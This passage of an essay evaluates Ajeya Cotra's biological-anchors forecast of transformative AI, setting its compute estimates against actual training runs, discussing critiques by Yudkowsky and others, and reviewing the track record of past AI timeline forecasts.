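To get from amounts to dates, the report combines three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists as better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy twice as much every 2.5 years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the economy of the richest country. By 2050 that is about $500 billion:

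$5 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar = 2 × 10³² FLOP

The medium-horizon anchor needs 150 times more, so better algorithms have to supply the difference.

*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) puts the overall result at about a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* quotes slightly different figures: 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. When Cotra released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

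By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040, though in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* she called putting numbers on such dates "a kind of insane and stressful exercise". The median moved mainly because she had come to think that AI able to do most AI research would be enough, since it would quickly build the rest, and that short training horizons might suffice for it. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

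### The lifetime anchor and actual training runs

The lifetime anchor is the only one that companies have had time to test. It starts from a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that total, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 10 times the total, Llama 3.1 405B 38 times and Grok-3 more than 100 times.

Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ to be enough. Models already needed far more data than a person, and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces and objects. Human engineering also tends to be less efficient than nature, especially in what it takes to make something. She multiplied the anchor by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", to get 10²⁷. Then she ruled out amounts that companies had already tried and reduced the odds of those they could easily afford, reasoning that someone would surely have built such a valuable machine if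 it were that cheap. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

The anchor assumes the methods of 2020, so the comparison has to allow for improvements since then. If better methods make training three times more efficient each year, one FLOP in February 2025 achieved as much as about 150 in 2020, and Grok-3's 10²⁶ FLOP were equivalent to 1.5 × 10²⁸. On that assumption, a training run has passed the anchor's median without the economy growing by anything like 30 percent a year. This is only mild evidence against the anchor, because a median leaves a 50 percent chance that the true amount is higher.

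Cotra thought the lifetime anchor could turn out to be right under two conditions. The model would have to be much smaller than the brain, running on perhaps 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s with a similar number of parameters, and the training task would have to have a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds. She considered the first quite unlikely and the second somewhat unlikely. Kimi K3 has 2.8 × 10¹² parameters, needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at four tokens a second, and, like other language models, learned mostly by predicting the next token. It has about a hundredth of the parameters of the network Cotra expected and runs on about a ten-thousandth of the computation.

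Her argument from the market also looks weaker now. In 2020, companies could have afforded to build much larger language models, which later proved very valuable, but nobody had tried yet.

### Why 2050 now looks late

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, examines why the report's date was wrong. It credits the report with foreseeing that progress would come from scale and with roughly predicting the boom in data centres. The report's main error was in the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The measured figures come from Epoch AI. The assumed growth in physical computation is the assumed total growth in effective compute divided by the assumed gain from algorithms.

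| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between growth of 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year. The medium-horizon anchor is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach it in 20 years, in 2040, and Cotra's date was later still because she expected spending to hit a ceiling. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in less than 11 years, in 2031. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 2032.

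The review's own corrected date, 2030, comes from a different model. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. Most of her error came from the evidence rather than this adjustment, since without it her rate would have been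 1.7-fold a year, still well short of 3.0.

Later studies have shown why image recognition was a poor guide. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, though anything from five to 14 months was plausible. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested particular inventions on small models to see how much of this improvement each explained. They could account for less than a hundredfold improvement out of an estimated 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from changes that help large models much more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

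If that is right, how much a better method adds to effective compute depends on scale. It may add little for someone with a small budget and a great deal for someone with a large one, and part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from building bigger models. A forecaster who extrapolates spending and algorithmic progress separately will then be wrong if spending slows, because algorithmic progress will seem to slow too.

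Some readers had noticed the weak point earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended mostly on a few trends continuing, and pointed out that the evidence on algorithms was thin. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress and criticised the report for treating such rates as single fixed values. Allowing for a wide range of rates would have given a much higher chance of an early date.

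### Was the amount right?

The strongest objections were to the anchors, which correcting the growth rates doesn't change. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky used a series of imaginary conversations, starting with Moravec in 1988, to argue that brains and machines use resources too differently for such comparisons to mean anything. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers reach 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect it when they reach the brain's operations per second. He also thought that if the current method was going to take until 2050, researchers would find a new one long before then.

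Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. He valued the anchors mainly for setting limits on the date rather than picking one year. If a machine could be built by brute force in 2050, a clever discovery could only make it earlier. This is a sensible way to set an upper limit, but people who plan around a median of 2050 are treating the date as more than that.

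Alexander judged that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared and that the scaling trends had mostly held. He also noted that the anchors hardly affected the result, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and left an estimate near the medium horizon.

Critics of his review replied that the amount had been the hard part, and that Cotra had got it wrong. Rough estimates work when each input is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. With five such inputs, the total error is typically less than a factor of five. But if one input is off by a factor of 10,000, so is the answer, and averaging it with other guesses of the same kind doesn't help. The critics took one anchor's dependence on the number of worms in the sea and soil as a sign that the method for choosing anchors was unsound. They also thought that models that reason at length when answering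 were just the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

The abilities of current models support much of this objection. Cotra wrote that the framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and less capable than mice. On the report's scale, a mouse brain does about 10¹² FLOP/s, about as much as Kimi K3 uses when it writes at talking speed. Kimi K3 took two hours to reproduce an astrophysics result that would take a researcher a week or more. So at least for language and reasoning, the brain's computing speed is a bad guide to how much computing speed a machine needs.

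The review also seems to misread one piece of evidence. Alexander rules out a horizon of seconds because models already complete tasks that take people hours, yet general AI has not arrived. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not of a task the finished model can do. If a model trained mainly on next-token prediction can complete tasks that take people hours, that is evidence for short horizons, although later training by reward uses longer tasks.

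Even so, an error in the compute requirement changes the forecast date less than the critics imply. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since Grok-3 and continues to do so, a tenfold error moves the date by about a year. At that rate, the largest runs are now equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 and would reach about 4 × 10³¹ by the middle of 2028. If transformative AI arrived then, the medium-horizon anchor would have been nearly 1,000 times too high, but the corrected forecast of 2031 would have been only three years late. This calculation is rough because the leading companies no longer publish how much computation they use.

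Some forecasters no longer base their estimates on the brain. AI Futures Project sets its requirement by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that models can complete, because these are evidence about actual machines. The dates still move a lot. The group's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster then moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 within a few months, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that timelines shortened slightly again.

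### What studies of past forecasts found

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the first large collection of such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of 257 statements made since 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, no matter when it was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those in predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that this range is convenient for predictors because it is soon enough to excite people but far enough away that being wrong won't embarrass them.

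When Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, reexamined the same collection, they found that people who worked on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps because optimists choose that field. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy concluded that the familiar story of endless hype was exaggerated. Most of the very optimistic forecasts came from between 1956 and 1973, and not everyone shared them even then. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, the median estimate for human-level AI was about 50 years away, or 2022.

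More recent surveys have erred towards caution. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2060. In the 2023 survey that date was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about automating all jobs, which sounds like nearly the same thing. AI Futures Project takes this gap as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the question. In a 2022 tournament, experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

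It can be hard to tell when a prediction has come true. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares what happened with experts' median dates for 32 milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur. It calls dating each achievement "hard and subjective". Armstrong had volunteers grade the predictions about everyday technology that Kurzweil made in 1999. They judged fewer than half of those for 2009 to be true, and more than half of those for 2019 to be plainly false. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test may still prove accurate, but that would not make him a reliable forecaster in general.

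AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain's computing power have "a surprisingly good track record", citing Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg. Their dates were certainly better than those of people who expected human-level AI in 1980, or never. But this is very little evidence that the method works. Kurzweil took up Moravec's approach and Legg got the idea from Kurzweil's book, so their three dates, which are within a few years of each other, are closer to one forecast than to three. Moravec also got 1984 and 2000 using the same method, and counting only the forecast he settled on leaves those dates out.
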